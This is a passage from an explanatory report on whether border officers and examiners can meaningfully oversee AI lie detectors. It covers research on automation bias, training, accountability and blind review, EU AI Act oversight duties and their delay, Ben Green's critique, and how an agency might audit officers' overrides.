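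A confidence score may also change the examiner's confidence in her own judgment. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there after they stopped using it. An officer who has used an overconfident system could therefore remain somewhat overconfident in later interviews without it.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

The table sets the main displays beside the accuracy of the machine that researchers used to test them.

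| Display | Machine's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as a count and a percentage | 20%, 40% or 60% | Less switching to the two weaker AIs, no change for the best |
| Accuracy as a percentage | 87% | More agreement, even when the stated figure was 50% |
| Highlighted words | 86–91% | More agreement with the verdict, even when the highlights were random |
| Explanation written by an AI | 70% | People caught fewer errors |
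| Relevant passages from the source | 70% | People judged about as well as with the full text |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 54% or 89% | People discounted extreme scores, especially accusations |

Of the three, only showing accuracy clearly reduced over-reliance on a lie detector. It did so by making people switch their answers less often in general, and the evidence that their final answers were more accurate is weaker. The displays used with hotel reviews need to be tested again with a machine that makes far more mistakes. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), which studies over-reliance with the same kind of review, shows how to set up such a test. It gives participants 20 reviews, and the model is wrong on eight of them.

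Until someone runs such tests with examiners, an agency has more reason to display a count of past successes and failures than a persuasive explanation. The agency should be prepared for the count to change how officers work. An officer who reads that about two in every 100 flagged travellers were lying may stop looking at the flags, which would usually be the right decision with a system that weak.

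## Do training, accountability and mandatory human review help?

An agency can also leave the tablet as it is and make officers answer for their decisions, train them on the software's mistakes, or have a second person confirm each accusation. Psychologists have tested all three, mostly on students and pilots using automated aids in simulators. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on examiners using an AI lie detector, so any prediction about examiners has to rely on results from other tasks.

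### Answerable for what?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different parts of their performance in a simulated flight with a fallible automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not held accountable.

Mosier and colleagues found that imposed accountability made no significant difference among professional pilots. Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for what happens in a cockpit, and an experimenter can add little to that. Working examiners may be more like the pilots than the students.

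Accountability may matter more when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. People with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Lie detectors' accuracy is closer to these levels than to the 94% of the flight simulator's aid. However, the study is only weak evidence because each combination of aid and accountability level had only about 13 people.

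Holding an examiner accountable for accuracy requires knowing when she was right, and an agency seldom finds out whether a traveller lied. It can more easily hold her accountable for her procedure, such as whether she checked the booking and wrote down what she found. Lerner and Tetlock, who reviewed the research on accountability in 1999, concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. When they know that person's opinion, they tend to move towards it. An examiner who has to explain her decisions to the manager who bought the software will therefore probably find more reasons to agree with the software.

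### Training reduces one error at a time

Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment that compared three kinds of training for students in the flight simulator. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to. The third group also learned about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, and about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

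Students who had heard about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those with the standard training. Those who had been ordered to verify followed 3.31, which was not reliably better than the standard training. The on-screen prompt, which reminded students to check each time, had no measurable effect. Even the students who had heard about the errors followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges in front of them were always right. None of the training reduced omission errors.

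Mosier and colleagues then tried the same kind of training and prompts on professional crews, in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001). Neither helped.

Another approach is to let people experience the aid's failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 participants who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly before acting than those who had only been told it could be wrong, but their checks were still incomplete. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment, also with 24 people, in which some participants experienced missed alarms during training. These participants later made fewer omission errors but were just as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis.

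| Training | People | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining both errors | Students | Down by a third | No change |
| Explaining both errors | Professional aircrews | No change | No change |
| Practice with wrong diagnoses | 24 participants | More checking, still incomplete | Not the target |
| Practice with missed alarms | 24 participants | No change | Fewer |

Studies with groups this small can miss real effects, so "no change" in the bottom row is weak evidence. Still, people seem to learn to watch for the kind of failure they have experienced. An examiner who has practised only on cases where the software flagged honest people as liars may become more careful with "lie" verdicts but keep accepting "truth" verdicts without checking them.

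The mix of practice cases also matters. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures influenced people more than its successes did. If half of the practice verdicts are wrong, an examiner may learn to ignore a system that is right 80% of the time. Showing her the true rate takes more cases. To see ten wrong "lie" verdicts and ten wrong "truth" verdicts, she would need about 100 practice cases in which the agency knows whether the person lied.

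General education about AI does not appear to solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received correct advice. The trial shows that wrong advice can still make doctors considerably less accurate after such a course, but it doesn't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done, because it included none.

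The students' results show that training can reduce automation bias, at least when people have something as reliable as the gauges to check the automation against. Examiners usually have nothing that reliable. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is right if "prevent" means eliminate.

### Two examiners, or one opinion signed twice

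Adding a second person did not help the students in the simulator, and professional crews did no better than single pilots. Skitka cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, which may help explain this. In one experiment, people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those watching alone.

The simulator pairs also shared a screen and received the same wrong instruction at the same moment. In polygraph programmes, a second examiner can instead rescore the charts after the test. The rescoring is blind if the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. In Krapohl and Dutton's experiment, the supposed truth about a suspect changed how examiners read even clear charts, which is a good argument for keeping such information from the second examiner.

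An invented example shows the value of a blind second review. Suppose an examiner accuses 60% of liars and 30% of honest people, and an accusation stands only if a second, equally good examiner agrees. Suppose also that if the second examiner sees the first's conclusion, she confirms nine out of ten accusations, whether or not the accused person is lying.

| | Liars accused | Honest people accused | Accusation multiplies the odds of lying by |
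|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Second examiner sees the first's conclusion | 54% | 27% | 2 |
| Second examiner judges blind | 36% | 9% | 4 |

In the middle row, the agency pays for two examiners and gets slightly fewer accusations, which are no more trustworthy than before. In the bottom row, an accusation is twice as informative, but the pair miss 64% of the liars. The example assumes that the two examiners' errors are unrelated. In practice, they read the same charts, and rescoring can't detect a badly worded question that upset an honest person, so the real figure would fall between 2 and 4.

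An AI verdict can undo this independence without either examiner noticing. If both see "lie" before they score, a wrong verdict can mislead both in the same direction, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Blind rescoring therefore needs to hide both the software's verdict and the first examiner's conclusion. Scoring before seeing the verdict would also protect the first examiner's initial score. But if an agency can hide the verdict from only one of them, it is easier to hide it from the reviewer, because she never has to question the traveller.

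### Never on the test alone

The US Department of Energy's polygraph regulations also bar the department and its contractors from taking adverse action against someone solely because of a polygraph result. Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which sets US standards for security clearances, has a similar rule about "technical calls", meaning the examiner's reading of the charts. The agency must have other significant information about the person.

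When lies are rare, the arithmetic supports such a rule. A "lie" verdict from the weekend-plans classifier of von Schenk and colleagues multiplies the odds of lying by 1.7. At a border where 1% of travellers lie, the odds after that verdict would be about 1.7 to 99. For lying to be more likely than not, the other evidence would have to be about 58 times as common among liars as among honest people. A forged visa might meet that standard, but nervousness or a vague answer would fall far short. A strict version of the rule would therefore make the decision depend almost entirely on the other evidence.

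The rule does not specify how strong the other evidence must be, so agencies can follow it more loosely. An examiner who has seen a "lie" verdict may look harder for discrepancies and find a small one of the kind most people's accounts contain. After a polygraph vetting test, examiners also question people about their reactions, and an admission then counts as separate information, which it sometimes is. But if the agency questions only the people who failed, it will get admissions only from them, and the test will appear more accurate than it is.

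The rule also does nothing about wrong "truth" verdicts, since it only protects people from a wrong "lie". Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. An agency worried about omission errors would also need a rule that a "truth" verdict alone cannot close an inquiry that other evidence has opened.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids most private employers in the United States to require or request lie detector tests. Its definition of a lie detector includes devices other than the polygraph that are used to judge honesty. Some security and drug companies, and employers investigating specific losses, may use the polygraph but no other device, and they cannot dismiss someone on the result alone. Government employers are exempt from the Act.

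### What the EU AI Act asks of the overseer

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, treats AI lie detectors as high-risk when public authorities use them in law enforcement or in migration, asylum and border control. The police uses listed in Statewatch's *Annex I* include systems that support law enforcement "as polygraphs or similar tools", and the same phrase appears under migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission gives the example of border guards at an airport who use an AI system to analyse a traveller during an interview led by an officer. An updated iBorderCtrl would almost certainly count as high-risk.

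Classifying a lie detector as high-risk under the Act neither permits nor bans it. The Act covers these tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other EU or national law, and according to its recitals, the classification does not make a polygraph lawful. The Act's ban on inferring emotions applies to workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so it might cover an employer's lie detector that reads fear from a face but would not cover the same software at a border. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include a European equivalent of Polygraph Next if it served only those purposes.

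The Act exempts some systems from its high-risk rules if they only perform preparatory tasks for a human decision. A supplier cannot use this exemption if its system profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or behaviour. Assessing whether a person is lying seems to fit that description. The European Commission reaches this conclusion about a neighbouring category, tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

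Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to provide the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls "automation bias". This applies in particular to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, such as AI lie detectors.

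The third group of students in the simulator received something close to the awareness that Article 14 calls for. It reduced one of their two kinds of error by a third but did not help the professional crews. Article 14 therefore identifies the right problem, but awareness is one of the weaker remedies that researchers have tested. The power it gives officers to disregard the output may be more useful, if they can do so without harming their careers.

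Article 14 also contains a rule requiring two people, but it
applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, and not to lie detectors. No authority may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration or border control. Article 14 therefore doesn't stop a single officer from acting on a lie detector's verdict. This ordering of the risks is strange, because reviewers can compare a face with a photograph but have nothing similar for checking whether an answer is true. The requirement to verify separately is still worth copying for lie detectors, since it is close to blind rescoring.

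Other articles require the supplier to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. None of these provisions requires anyone to show that the overseers catch wrong verdicts.

### When these duties begin

Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, enacted the delay. For lie detectors in policing and migration, Articles 14 and 26 and the related duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, Article 26 or the list of high-risk uses.

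Public authorities and their suppliers have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, if a model was on the market or in service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly. The December 2027 cutoff applies to the date when the first unit of that model went on sale or into use. A border agency could therefore buy a lie detector in 2029 and run it without these safeguards until August 2030, if someone had lawfully bought the same model by November 2027.

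The same law weakened a duty that already applies. Since February 2025, organisations that use AI had been required to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it sufficiently. The amended Article 4 requires only measures to support that understanding, and organisations need not guarantee any particular level. An agency could probably comply with an online course. The European Union also now requires the Commission's guidance to cover the duties of organisations using high-risk systems, as well as the technical requirements. The Commission could use that guidance to describe competent oversight of a lie detector, and it would be the natural place to ask for evidence.

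EU data protection law separately restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency can try to avoid this restriction by having an officer sign the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. Police fall under a different EU law with a similar restriction, so the ruling may not carry over in every detail. But it suggests that how far officers follow a lie detector could affect whether using it is legal.

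### Can anyone do the job the law gives them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. All of them assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

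Green disputes this. In the evidence he reviews, people mostly cannot tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and they often make outcomes worse when they override it. He argues that when a government requires human review anyway, a tool too unreliable to use alone becomes acceptable because a person makes the final decision. The agency can say it has a safeguard, the supplier can say its product only advises, and if something goes wrong, a low-level official who had little chance of preventing it gets the blame.

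Lie detection fits the first step well, since Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants could not pick out the machine's mistakes and did better when they had little freedom to overrule it. More recent research on hiring and lending found a similar problem. In an experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's own research centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made such decisions with AI advice, and they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

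The second step is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the rule. But the European border trials and the Pentagon's plans fit the pattern, since they all come with the assurance that a human decides. That assurance would be worth little if the human mostly followed the software's verdict, or if she ignored it and the agency had wasted its money on the software.

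Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to present evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Defenders of human review can reply that most of the experiments gave people an impossible job, because participants had no way to check the verdict, whereas a border officer often does. On this view, review fails when the reviewer only judges the same material again. It can succeed if she has enough time, evidence from outside the interview and the software, real authority to reject the verdict, and someone who audits how she uses that authority.

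This reply is sound but incomplete, and the polygraph study by Cushman and Horvath gives it some support, since combining independent human and computer judgments reduced errors. But the conditions are hard to meet, if only because independent checks take time. At a border where 1% of 1,000 travellers lie, the weekend-plans classifier would flag about 474 people. If each check takes ten minutes, checking them all would take officers 79 hours, to find about eight liars. If an agency can't spare those hours, its officers will sign without checking. It could raise the threshold until officers had time to check every flag, but it would then miss more liars.

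Independent evidence is also easier to find for some questions than for others. A traveller's hotel booking leaves a record, but there may be nothing to check when a vetting examiner asks an applicant whether he has ever thought of betraying his country. Green's objection is therefore strongest in screening of that kind and weakest where an officer can check a specific claim within minutes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because anyone who says that review works under four conditions should be willing to show that a particular agency meets them, which is most of what Green asks for. They still disagree about whether an authority can start using a lie detector before it has this evidence. The AI Act lets it start once it has assigned competent overseers, whereas Green would make it wait until a test had shown that those overseers improve the decisions.

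### What an audit of overrides would record

An agency that wants to know whether its overseers do anything useful has to keep records for the purpose. The logs that a lie detector generates automatically may show what it displayed and when, but not what the officer thought. For each person examined, an audit would need:

- the officer's estimate of the chance of lying before she saw the verdict
- the verdict, the score, the threshold and the version of the software
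- what she checked afterwards, how long it took and what she found
- her final decision, and her reason if it differed from the verdict
- what the agency later learned about whether the person had lied

The last item often arrives late or not at all. Logs kept for six months could be deleted before an investigation ends, so the agency would have to keep at least a sample for longer, within the limits data protection rules set on retention.

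Counting how often officers overrule the software can't separate good oversight from bad, but it is easy, so managers will be tempted to do it and skip most of this. Suppose the software flags 100 people, of whom 20 are lying and 80 are honest.

| Officer | Flags overruled | Honest people cleared (of 80) | Liars cleared (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs every flag | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Overrules every second flag without looking | 50% | 40 | 10 |
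| Overrules half after checking documents | 50% | 48 | 2 |
| Overrules every flag | 100% | 80 | 20 |

The two officers in the middle of the table have the same override rate, but one adds nothing, while the other clears more honest people and lets through a fifth as many liars. A low rate is just as ambiguous. If 95 of the 100 flagged people were lying, an officer who overruled only five flags might be doing excellent work. With the numbers in the table, she would leave at least 75 honest people accused.

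A high override rate can mean that officers are alert, that the software is often wrong, or that officers distrust it so much that they no longer read its verdicts. A rate that falls over the years could reflect growing complacency or better software. The agency can only tell these explanations apart by measuring how often officers overrule correct verdicts and how often they overrule wrong ones, which requires knowing who was lying.

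The agency will not find this out from ordinary cases, because officers investigate the people they stop and learn almost nothing about the people they let through. It could fully investigate a random sample of travellers, whatever the software and the officer concluded, but this would impose on honest people who have given no cause for it. It could also send volunteers through the checkpoint, some with false stories and some with true ones, without telling the officers. Volunteers who were wrongly searched would have agreed to that possibility. The guards who carried mock bombs past the kiosk in Warsaw did something similar.

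Such tests give rough estimates. If officers correctly overrule 35 of 50 wrong verdicts on volunteers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. A test of this size can show whether officers as a group are approving every verdict, but it can't rank individual officers.

Ranking them would be a mistake in any case, and so would setting a target for overrides. Officers who have to overrule 10% of flags can meet the target by picking the ones nobody will question, however often the software is wrong.
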